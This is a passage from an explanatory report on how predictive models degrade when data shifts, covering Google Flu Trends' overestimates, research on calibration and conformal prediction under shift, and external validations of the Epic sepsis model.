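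The following winter was not mild, and the gap between Google's estimates and the official figures became easy to see. Keith Winstein, an MIT graduate student in computer science and former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, was among those who noticed it. In an interview for WBUR's *More On Google Flu Trends* (2013), published on 15 January, he said that the official figure had just fallen from 5.6% to 4.3% while Google's had risen from 7.9% to 8.6%. The two had never been so far apart. Winstein said it was too soon to tell whether Google was wrong or merely early.

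Less than two weeks later, he had a chart titled *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (Winstein, 2013). *Nature* reported the problem in February. In March, his slides for a talk, *The 2012–2013 Divergence of Google Flu Trends* (Winstein, 2013), showed that Flu Trends had also overestimated flu levels in France by 72%, and that its estimate for New England was 3.7 times the official one.

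Google's website made it hard to see how the system had performed in the past. After the 2009 revision, the public chart replaced the first model's estimates for the pandemic with what the new model would have estimated, and most of the curve was training data. According to Winstein, Google declined to share the original estimates for 2008–09. Lazer and colleagues later found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years contained the 2008 model's results. They could confirm this only because the Internet Archive had kept an old copy of the site.

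### One flu season, several official peaks

Accounts of the winter of 2012–13 differ on the official figure for the peak and on the size of Google's error. The weekly figures that Copeland and colleagues published explain most of these differences.

| Week beginning | CDC | Flu Trends | Same model, retrained on 2003–12 | Elastic Net model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
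| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 5.15% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

The official peak was Christmas week. CDC first reported a figure of 5.6% for that week in *2012-2013 Influenza Season Week 52 ending December 29, 2012*, which warns that all its data are preliminary. By February, after late reports had come in, the season's highest weekly figure was 6.1%, according to *Influenza Activity* (Blanton, Epperson and colleagues, 2013).

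Flu Trends peaked at 10.56%, three weeks after the official peak of 6.07%. Its peak was 74% higher than the official peak and 134% higher ("more than double" in many accounts) than the official figure of 4.52% for the same week. Olson and colleagues compare total flu visits above the normal baseline over the whole season, and by that measure Flu Trends was 2.68 times too high. All these figures are correct, but the same-week comparison is the one that matters to someone reading the estimate in mid-January.

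The CDC's Christmas peak is a little suspect because people put off routine appointments over the holidays, which raises the share of visits for flu-like illness even if no more people are ill. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (Martin, Xu and Yasui, 2014) found that the number of flu-like visits peaked two weeks after Christmas week. Flu Trends was therefore three weeks late by the official percentage, but only one week late by the number of patients. However, the share of laboratory samples that tested positive for flu also peaked in Christmas week, so the official peak was not just a product of the holidays. The holidays also cannot explain Flu Trends' estimate of more than 10% in mid-January.

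### Two more revisions and the end of the service

Google announced a revised model in October 2013, more than nine months after the peak, and applied it to estimates from 1 August onward. Copeland and colleagues describe two improvements. One reduced the influence of certain queries when flu was getting heavy news coverage. The other was Elastic Net, a method that gives each query its own weight and shrinks the weights of the less useful ones.

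The new estimates were lower, but they were still above the official figures in 23 of the next 31 weeks. Lazer and colleagues found that Flu Trends overestimated that winter's peak by about 30%, while Martin and colleagues found 9%. Flu Trends again peaked a week after the official figures, so the two results may again differ because one compares the peaks and the other compares figures for the same week. When *Live Science* asked about the criticism in March 2014, a Google spokeswoman pointed to a blog post that described improvement as "an iterative process" (*Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*).

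The last revision, in the autumn of 2014, changed the basic design. The model had previously used official data only in training, but Stefansen announced that it would now take in the CDC's figures as the season progressed. Kandula and Shaman found no marked improvement in this version. Google closed the public service in August 2015. Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) gives no reason for the closure, but says that the company would supply its search data to the CDC and to researchers at Columbia University and at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard, who could build their own models.

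### Why the estimates ran high

Google's engineers blamed the error on alarming news reports about a severe flu season, which they thought had led healthy people to search for flu. The system had a filter that removed sudden jumps in a query's traffic, but the engineers had designed it for spikes lasting three to seven days, the usual length of a burst of news. In 2012–13, the extra searching lasted all season.

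News can have this effect. When Flu Trends launched, a *New York Times* article gave one of the model's actual queries as an example, and the engineers immediately saw more people typing it, so they kept the list of queries secret from then on.

Lazer and colleagues were not convinced that news coverage explained the errors. Coverage does not account for the overestimates of 2011–12, a mild season. They also thought coverage in 2012–13 was unlikely to have exceeded that of the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the 2009 pandemic, when the model had done relatively well. Google's chart comparing news coverage with the model's errors could not resolve this question, because it appeared to omit news from before mid-2010.

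The point about earlier scares is weaker than it looks because Google built the 2009 model in September of that year, from data that included both the bird flu winter and the first months of the pandemic. The model was therefore bound to fit those periods fairly well. The only real test was the autumn of 2009, which the model passed.

A second possible explanation is that Google had changed its own search engine. In June 2011 it began to suggest additional search terms alongside its results, and in February 2012 it began to list possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone who looked up a cough might then search for flu treatments because Google had suggested it. Flu Trends would count the extra search as a sign of more illness, although nobody else had fallen ill. The company that runs a model can cause this sort of drift by altering the process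 that produces its data, even if the disease and the patients stay the same.

The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The long run of overestimates began two months after the first change, and searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from the flu rose and fell with the errors. But Google reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, so it would be easy to match one to almost any date. There had also been large errors earlier. Kandula and Shaman's regional figures show a higher average squared error in 2010–11, before either change, than in 2011–12, though a mild season tends to keep that measure low.

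The third possible cause is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. Google chose from 50 million queries to match 1,152 data points, so some queries were bound to fit by luck or because they were popular in winter. The data points were also less informative than their number suggests, because in any given week the nine regions were mostly going through the same flu season. Cook and colleagues replied that the model had done just as well on a season they had held back from training. But that season was another normal winter, so the test could not show whether the model was tracking flu or the time of year.

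Overfitting is a good explanation for the errors in 2009, when flu came outside its usual season. It is less convincing for 2011 to 2013, because there is no obvious reason accidental patterns would make the estimates too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

The table above also bears on Winstein's question of whether more frequent retraining would have helped. When the engineers retrained the same model on data up to 2012, its error for the week of 13 January fell from 6.0 points to 3.7. An annual update would therefore have removed about two fifths of that week's error, but the estimate would still have been far too high. Elastic Net reduced the error to 1.3 points, but the engineers chose that method after they had seen the original model's errors that season.

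Most likely, a lasting change in how people searched, quite possibly caused by Google itself, raised the estimates from 2011, and a winter of frightening news then raised them much further. Outsiders cannot work out how much each contributed, because Google never published the model's queries. Keeping the queries secret prevented curious searchers from skewing the estimates, but it also kept other researchers from finding out what was wrong with the model.

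### Last week's figure did better

The errors matter more because people could have made a timely estimate simply by taking the CDC's most recent figures and assuming little had changed.

The most often cited comparison, which Lazer's group published in March 2014, measured how far each method was from the official percentage on average. Flu Trends was off by 0.486 percentage points. A forecast built from official figures at least two weeks old, adjusted for the time of year, was off by 0.311. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches contained useful information that the old official figures lacked.

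Martin and colleagues tested an even simpler method on the period from October 2010 to July 2013, using the CDC's first, incomplete figure for the previous week as the estimate for the current week. The sum of its squared errors was 17.0, against 177.4 for Flu Trends. Much of the difference comes from one bad winter, because squaring gives large errors extra weight.

They then used Flu Trends only for the direction and relative size of the change since the previous week. The method multiplies the percentage change in the Flu Trends estimate by 0.65 and applies the result to the previous week's official figure. In the week of 6 January 2013, for example, the Flu Trends estimate rose 17%, from 8.62% to 10.11%. Multiplying by 0.65 gives 11%, and raising the previous week's first official figure of 4.3% by 11% gives 4.8%. The CDC's eventual figure was 4.33%. Repeating the previous week's figure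 would have been closer that time, but the correction was more accurate over the whole period, with a total squared error of 12.1.

This correction was available before the 2012–13 season. Using only earlier data, Martin and colleagues got almost the same multiplier, 0.66. But the multiplier varied from 0.35 to 1.0 between regions, and the best value for the model that Google introduced in 2013 was 1.1.

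The 2013 model was the first that could compete with simple methods. In its first winter, its total squared error was 3.8, compared with 5.7 for using the previous week's official figure as the estimate. Lazer and colleagues also found it slightly more accurate than forecasts from official data, but the comparison covered only about 30 weeks, so the difference could have been due to chance.

### The case for the defence

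Google's engineers had said from the beginning that Flu Trends should supplement official surveillance, not replace it, and had warned that panic among healthy people might inflate its estimates. Others at Google made stronger claims. Larry Brilliant, a co-author of the original research, said on American television in May 2009 that Flu Trends "outperforms" the expensive surveillance systems of the CDC and the World Health Organization by two or three weeks.

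Kandula and Shaman, who work on flu forecasting at Columbia University, argue that critics judged Flu Trends against a standard it was never designed to meet. Most studies compared its estimates with the CDC's final figures, which weren't available when the estimates were made. An official making a decision that week had only the CDC's first release, which was based on incomplete reports and could itself be wrong. A fair test would measure how much Flu Trends added to the information the official already had.

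They first compared both sources with the final figures, leaving out 2012–13 so that it would not dominate the results. The average squared error was 0.364 for Flu Trends and 0.143 for the CDC's first release. Flu Trends did worse even by this fairer standard, but it was available about a week sooner.

They then built a correction. Each week, a standard statistical model used the latest Flu Trends estimate, plus the Flu Trends and official figures for the previous three weeks, to estimate how far off Flu Trends tended to be. Outside 2012–13, this cut the average squared error by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215. For 2012–13, the paper's abstract reports an 80% reduction, but its detailed results show an 89% reduction, from 5.753 to 0.617. By either figure, a routine adjustment using only data available at the time would have prevented most of the failure.

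By the paper's own figures, the corrected estimates had a larger error (0.215) than the CDC's first release (0.143), although the paper says they were more accurate. They did improve on what appears to be a forecast made a week ahead from official data alone, which had an error of 0.301. That improvement is still useful because the first release does not yet exist when the forecast is made. The corrected estimates beat this forecast in four of the five seasons, all except 2012–13.

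Kandula and Shaman also made forecasts one to four weeks ahead. Adding the corrected Flu Trends estimates to the official data reduced the average squared error by about a fifth, from 0.761 to 0.605, and helped in every season and in all but two regions. The benefit may have been smaller in hospitals. Andrea Dugas, an emergency doctor at Johns Hopkins, told Michigan Public (2014) that Flu Trends had improved her team's forecasts of flu patients, but that confirmed cases contributed most.

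This is a good defence of search data but a weaker one of the service Google ran. The public website showed uncorrected estimates, even though the official figures needed to correct them came out every Friday. Until the final season, Google used those figures only when it trained the model. Most of the failure was avoidable because, unlike with a fraud model, recent outcomes were available to correct the estimates.

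### Search-based flu estimates after 2015

Researchers kept using search data to track flu after Google closed the website. In November 2015 a Harvard team published a new method, which Medical Xpress' *Chance for advance flu warning in search-based tracking method* (2015) reported as a possible source of early warnings. The method combined Google searches with other data and recalibrated itself continually, according to The Living Library's *New flu tracker uses Google search data better than Google*. Google also gave researchers direct access to its search data, so they could choose their own queries and no longer had to correct the output of a secret model.

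Kandula and Shaman used such data to make their own estimates, and reported no large errors for the 2017–18 or 2018–19 flu seasons. Both seasons had large, unusually long outbreaks, the kind of departure from normal that had caused Flu Trends to fail.

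## Why a model's stated confidence does not fall: research from 2015 on

Many predictive models attach a probability to each answer. When the world changes and a model's new cases look less like its training data, these probabilities usually fall too little to warn anyone, and sometimes they rise. People tend to read 99% as a sign that the model is reliable, but it can be just as high after the model has become outdated.

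### Distance from a boundary

A logistic model fitted to patients whose blood measurement *x* ranged from 0 to 6 might give the probability of a disease as 1/(1 + exp(−(*x* − 3))). The probability is 0.5 at *x* = 3, the boundary where the model switches from predicting no disease to predicting disease. It rises to 0.95 at *x* = 6, the top of the training range, and to 0.99995 at *x* = 13, far above any reading in the training data. A reading that high might mean a different illness or a broken instrument, but the formula depends only on the distance from the boundary, not on how many training patients had similar readings. A logistic model with dozens of inputs works the same way, with a weighted sum in place of *x*.

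A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions and returns the share of training cases in the final branch that had the outcome. Suppose the outermost branch holds everyone with *x* above 5. If the training patients were spread evenly and followed the curve above, about 92% of those in that branch had the disease, so the tree returns 92% at 5.5, at 13 and at 1,000. Many models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, but once *x* is above the highest threshold in any tree, each tree's output is constant, so their sum is constant too.

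The same freezing appears in forecasts of buildings' heating needs, one of seven engineering problems that Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) study in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They trained models on simulated buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested them on buildings with 40%, where the average heating load was 25.4 kWh per square metre. Two tree-based models predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%. A group of five neural networks continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training cases, moved back towards its starting assumption and predicted 21.9, but its margin of error widened. Unlike the logistic formula and the tree, its formula includes the distance to the training cases.

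### Neural networks far from their training data

In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported that image-recognition networks gave high-confidence answers for pictures that people could not recognise as anything. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that networks built from ReLU units, a very common class, must have inputs like this. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero.

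1. Every unit is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the whole network is a plain linear formula. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many on-off patterns, and each pattern governs one region of the possible inputs.
2. Take almost any input and keep multiplying it by larger numbers, so that it moves away in a straight line. The regions have no dents, so a straight line cannot leave one and come back. It must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
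3. Inside that last region, the score for each possible answer changes at a constant rate. Unless two answers have identical formulas, which hardly ever happens in a trained network, one of them pulls ahead and its lead grows without limit.
4. The network converts these leads into probabilities much as the logistic formula does, so the probability of the leading answer approaches 100%.

The usual fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant that developers choose using held-out data. It can't help here, because a lead that grows without limit still does so after being divided by a constant. Some older networks avoid the problem because they compute scores by adding up an input's similarities to stored examples. When an input is far from all the examples, the scores approach zero, so with ten possible answers each gets a probability of about 10%.

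The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel brightness is bounded, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on ordinary images. A network that sorted small photographs into ten kinds of object was right 91% of the time on familiar material, with an average confidence of 95%. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten kinds, its average confidence fell only to 80%. Extra training on noise images, with a penalty for confident answers, cut that figure to 26%. The training helped least on unfamiliar photographs from the collection most like the original one, where average confidence stayed at 76%.

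Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report a more hopeful result in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. In eight datasets, mostly of images, predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the base rate of each answer. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the network's fixed terms.

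The theorem concerns inputs multiplied without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues used inputs such as blurred photographs and sketches, so the two results are compatible. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images altered by an adversary, and they do not yet know exactly when the pattern holds. Even where it does hold, a drift towards the base rate may not look like a warning. At the invented hospital, a network that returned the base rate for an unfamiliar patient would give a score of 10%, below the 20% threshold, and no nurse would get an alert.

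### Turning up the shift by degrees

Researchers had developed many better ways of calculating confidence, but had mostly tested them on data like the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared the main methods on progressively altered data. They rotated handwritten digits and applied 16 kinds of distortion to photographs, each at five strengths. They also tested a text classifier on newsgroups missing from its training data. For a model of clicks on online adverts, they replaced a growing share of the category codes with random ones, to roughly imitate how such codes come and go.

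Their main measure of calibration groups predictions by stated confidence, measures each group's gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. The table gives this error in percentage points. For the photographs (a standard set called CIFAR-10), a quarter of the distorted versions had an error below the lower quartile, and another quarter had an error above the upper quartile.

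| Method | Photographs, lower quartile | Photographs, median | Photographs, upper quartile | Advert clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| Dropout (many runs with random parts switched off) | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 11.6 |
| Ensemble (average of ten separately trained networks) | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 14.1 |

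Every method got worse as the shift grew, and their ranking changed. Temperature scaling beat the ensemble where errors were small but did much worse where they were large. On the advert data it was worse than leaving the model uncorrected, presumably because the developers had tuned its constant to conditions that no longer held. The ensemble also lost its advantage on this measure there, although it still did best on most other measures. On the digits, a Bayesian method with the lowest accuracy on normal images held up best under heavy shift, but Ovadia and colleagues struggled to get it to work on larger problems. A developer who chose a method by its calibration on familiar data would often have chosen the wrong one.

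### What newer methods have changed

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still calls calibration on familiar data "a weak predictor of behavior under shift". But methods for quantifying uncertainty have improved, and researchers now test them on real-world changes.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including classifying mammograms from different scanners and tissue slides from laboratories that use different stains. Models that started from a foundation model (a large network already trained on a broad range of images) were better calibrated after a shift than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of them did best. Single models also improved when the researchers tuned the confidence scores with some unrelated pictures of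 textures mixed in, about a tenth as many as the real images, but this often made ensembles worse. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images, so a developer may have to accept less reliable confidence scores in everyday use to protect against a change that may not come.

Results on satellite images were worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 image encoders, most of which had been pretrained either on satellite and aerial images or on everyday photographs. On two of the datasets, both groups had a calibration error of about 2 points in clear conditions. Under simulated cloud, the error rose to 25 points for the encoders trained on everyday photographs and 44 for those trained on satellite and aerial images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15%, but confidence stayed so high that a rule for sending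 uncertain images to a person would have sent almost none. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles restored the lost calibration. A Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with no pretraining, while Lehmann and colleagues mostly compared two kinds of pretraining. The satellite study also kept each encoder fixed, so the members of an ensemble probably had the same weaknesses.

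Language models are overconfident about the future too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested leading models of late 2025 on 300 questions from a prediction market. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated, with 69% accuracy and an average gap of 12 points between confidence and accuracy. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had a gap of nearly 40 points at comparable accuracy. Such a test needs events later than the training data, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's real cutoff can be a few months after the stated one. If outcomes did leak into the training data, they would probably make the models look better by raising their accuracy. The test covered only forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the models are less confident about events after the cutoff than about events before it.

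### Why a guaranteed range loses its guarantee

Unlike the other methods, conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. It puts a range around each forecast, and a set share of those ranges, say 95%, will contain the true value, however bad the underlying model is.

To use the method, developers hold back 99 past cases, run the model on them and rank the errors by size. They use the 95th smallest error as the margin above and below every new forecast. If a new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and so within the margin.

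Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the earlier ones (statisticians require the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information). After a shift, the new errors may all rank among the largest of the past errors. If errors follow a bell curve and double in size, a margin set to catch 95% of true values catches only about 67%, while the range on the screen stays exactly as wide. A change in the base rate alone can also reduce coverage, because some outcomes are harder to predict than others. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this failure by changing only the mix of diagnoses in a test set.

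Lawal and colleagues measured how much less often 95% ranges from 12 methods contained the true value after the data shifted. On familiar data, the conformal methods' ranges contained it at least 94.6% of the time in every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, ranges from the 11 methods that always return one contained it 40% to 75% of the time on average. The Gaussian process and its conformal version did best, but partly because their ranges were very wide. In one setting, the Gaussian process's ranges for the wear of a ship's turbine were safe but useless because they were twice as wide as the whole spread of real values.

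The pandemic was a harsher test. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020, set the margins on records from February to July, and tested the models on later records. These models choose among categories, so each "range" is a list of possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. The hit rate fell to between 12% and 22% on three tasks but stayed at 99.9% on another. At least two of the failed models were already fragile because they relied heavily on the sales document number, which is new for almost every order. Still, when Lee repeated the test on data from 2018 and 2019, the drops in hit rate were at least six times smaller.

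Both known repairs need information that a deployed model may not have. The first gives more weight to held-back cases that resemble the new ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows that this restores the guarantee if only the mix of inputs has changed and the developers know by how much. In tests by Lawal and colleagues, the weighted method returned an infinite range, which amounts to no answer, for 85% of cases under hard shift. That is the right response when no old case resembles the new one, and it is one of the few examples of a model's own output revealing a problem. Even so, the method gave finite ranges for 3% of the hard cases about the strength of old concrete, and only 67% of those ranges contained the true value.

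The second repair widens the ranges after each miss and narrows them after each hit. It works under any kind of shift, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that its guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average over the whole stream of cases. It also can't be used when outcomes arrive after a long delay. On Lee's three failed tasks, it raised the hit rate by 48 to 72 percentage points, but for one of them the lists then contained at least 74% of the 459 possible answers.

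### When the model states no confidence

Many deployed models give no probability or range. Flu Trends gave one percentage for the week, and a nurse at the invented hospital may see an alert without the 47% behind it. Arguably, such a model can't be overconfident, and the people who read its output supply the confidence themselves, probably from how well it has done before. That seems true of Flu Trends. The research on probabilities explains little about its errors, and part of the fault was presenting an estimate without a margin of error.

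An alert is different because it goes out only when a probability the nurse does not see crosses a threshold. When that probability is overconfident, the nurse still gets an alert that looks like every other alert.

Displaying a range would not have been a reliable fix either. One dataset Lawal and colleagues used comes from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian city street. They trained models on data from before December 2004 to convert the sensor's readings into carbon monoxide levels, then applied them to its first winter. At most 1.6% of winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any one input, so the data did not look unusual. But cold weather and the ageing of the sensor had changed the relationship between its readings and carbon monoxide levels, which is concept drift. In each month from December to March, the Gaussian process's 95% ranges contained the true level only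 69% to 74% of the time, while those of a standard conformal method contained it 86% to 93% of the time. On held-back hours from before December, both methods' ranges had contained the true level at least 93% of the time.

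## The Epic sepsis model outside the hospitals it was built on, 2018 to 2026

The Epic sepsis model was already inaccurate at many hospitals when researchers first tested it there, unlike Flu Trends, which tracked the official figures closely in its first winters and became less accurate later. Epic Systems, which supplies the record software for about two fifths of the US inpatient market, built the first version of the model using data from patients at three health systems and then offered it to its other customers.

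Sepsis, the organ failure that an infection can cause, contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but no single test confirms the diagnosis, so doctors often have to act on suspicion and would benefit from an early warning. Without such a test, it is also hard to say afterwards when a patient's sepsis began, or even whether the patient had it.

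### From a patient's record to an alert

The first version is a logistic regression that gives a score from 0 to 100. It is penalised, meaning that the fitting procedure shrinks the less useful weights, as Elastic Net did for Flu Trends. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the kinds of input: demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Epic fitted the weights to about 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic released the model generally in 2018, though hospitals in Colorado were already running it in 2017.

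The record system recalculates each patient's score throughout the stay, every 15 minutes at many hospitals. Each hospital chooses its own alert threshold, and Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8. Two public hospitals in Houston used 6. Once a patient had reached that score, a pop-up interrupted the doctor or nurse who opened the chart (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*). Bennett and colleagues describe the score as an estimated percentage chance of sepsis. By that description, alerting at a score of 6 means accepting almost 16 false alarms for each true one.

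### What the Michigan researchers found

In June 2021 a University of Michigan team published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, and calibration was also poor. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's documentation gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

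At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, a false negative rate of 67%.

Many of the 843 patients were already getting antibiotics. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. Some news reports misstated this as 7% of the patients whom doctors had missed, which the study did not report. On average, staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one of the 183.

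Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" configuration without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses could use a higher one to get fewer false alarms. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

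The argument about thresholds is weak. Six was within Epic's suggested range, and Kamran and colleagues report that the Michigan hospital used it for its real alerts. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The point about the 183 patients is better, because an alert is most useful when doctors have not yet acted. Still, some of those patients may have been treated late for reasons other than a missed diagnosis.

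In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that the researchers and Epic differed over what sepsis is and when it starts. He did not accuse Epic of a miscalculation.

### Billing codes as the answer to be predicted

Epic had identified past cases of sepsis by their billing codes, which hospital staff assign for insurers. Singh called this "imprecise". *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* makes the same complaint about discharge codes in general: they misclassify some patients, and coding differs between institutions. (Ostermayer and colleagues write that Epic used lactate values to define cases, but the paper they cite for this, by Bennett and colleagues, does not mention it.)

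Billing codes also don't record when sepsis began, so a developer has to choose an onset time. According to Singh, Epic used the time when clinicians intervened. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will treat sepsis. If doctors miss a case and nobody enters the code, the patient appears in the training data as not having sepsis.

The Michigan team used billing codes too, but also required two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. Patients could instead qualify under the CDC's surveillance criteria.

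Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked at Epic, kept diagnosis codes as the outcome in their test of 8,206 hospitalisations in Colorado. The AUROC was 0.73, closer to Epic's range than Michigan's 0.63 but still below it. The use of diagnosis codes therefore probably explains some of the gap between Epic's and Michigan's results, though the two tests also involved different hospitals and may have counted different scores.

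Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated the effect of the definition. They took one set of scores, from Epic's second version, for 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham hospitals, and compared it with three standard definitions:

- Sepsis-3, the usual choice in clinical research, requires signs of a suspected infection and a marked worsening of organ function. It gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89.
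- The definition behind US hospital quality reporting gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94.
- The CDC's surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85.

Even small differences in how researchers apply the Sepsis-3 definition can markedly change a model's measured performance when the patients and scores stay the same, according to *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance within and across* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024).

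### Antibiotics as an input

The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. At 10:15 the system recalculates the score with that order, the score passes 6, and the doctor gets an alert to consider sepsis. At 10:55 the patient meets the formal criteria. A researcher who later compares alerts with outcomes will count this as a correct prediction made 40 minutes early, although the doctor learned nothing from the alert.

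The example is invented, but its 55-minute gap is the median time by which antibiotic orders preceded the formal criteria among the Michigan patients with sepsis who received antibiotics. Researchers call the problem label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome being predicted. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) notes that such data can make a score very accurate but still reach the record too late to help.

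Kamran and colleagues measured the effect on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020. They took each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
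| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

A "sign of treatment" was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to look for sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the first such order, the model did no better than guessing.

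Leakage is unlikely to account for the whole drop in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, because any model has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the two models are comparable, more than half of the drop would have happened without leakage. Taking the highest score may also have contributed. A patient without sepsis who stays for three days has hundreds of chances to get a high score, while a patient with sepsis may have only a few before treatment starts.

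Tests elsewhere also found that alerts came late. In Colorado, the score reached 5 at a median of seven hours after staff drew blood for the first lactate test. In Houston in 2023, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and only 7.6% of all alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. A study of 2019 and 2020 data, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, concluded that the model appeared to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis".

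*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) puts the published AUROCs for the first version of the Epic model between 0.47 and 0.83. Kamran and colleagues obtained AUROCs across that entire range from one model at one hospital by changing only which scores they counted. An AUROC for a sepsis model means little without the definition of sepsis and the cutoff for counting scores.

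### The same weights in nine hospitals

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. A study published in 2023 tested the first version on more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained AUROCs for the individual hospitals, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. About 12% of encounters involved sepsis at the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56, compared with 4% at one of the two hospitals with the highest.

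A higher rate of sepsis does not by itself lower the AUROC, which stayed the same at the invented hospital when sepsis cases halved. But a higher rate probably means that a hospital's patients are sicker in general, and sicker patients without sepsis are harder to tell apart from those who have it. Someone being treated for advanced cancer, for example, may have a fast pulse and abnormal blood counts without having sepsis.

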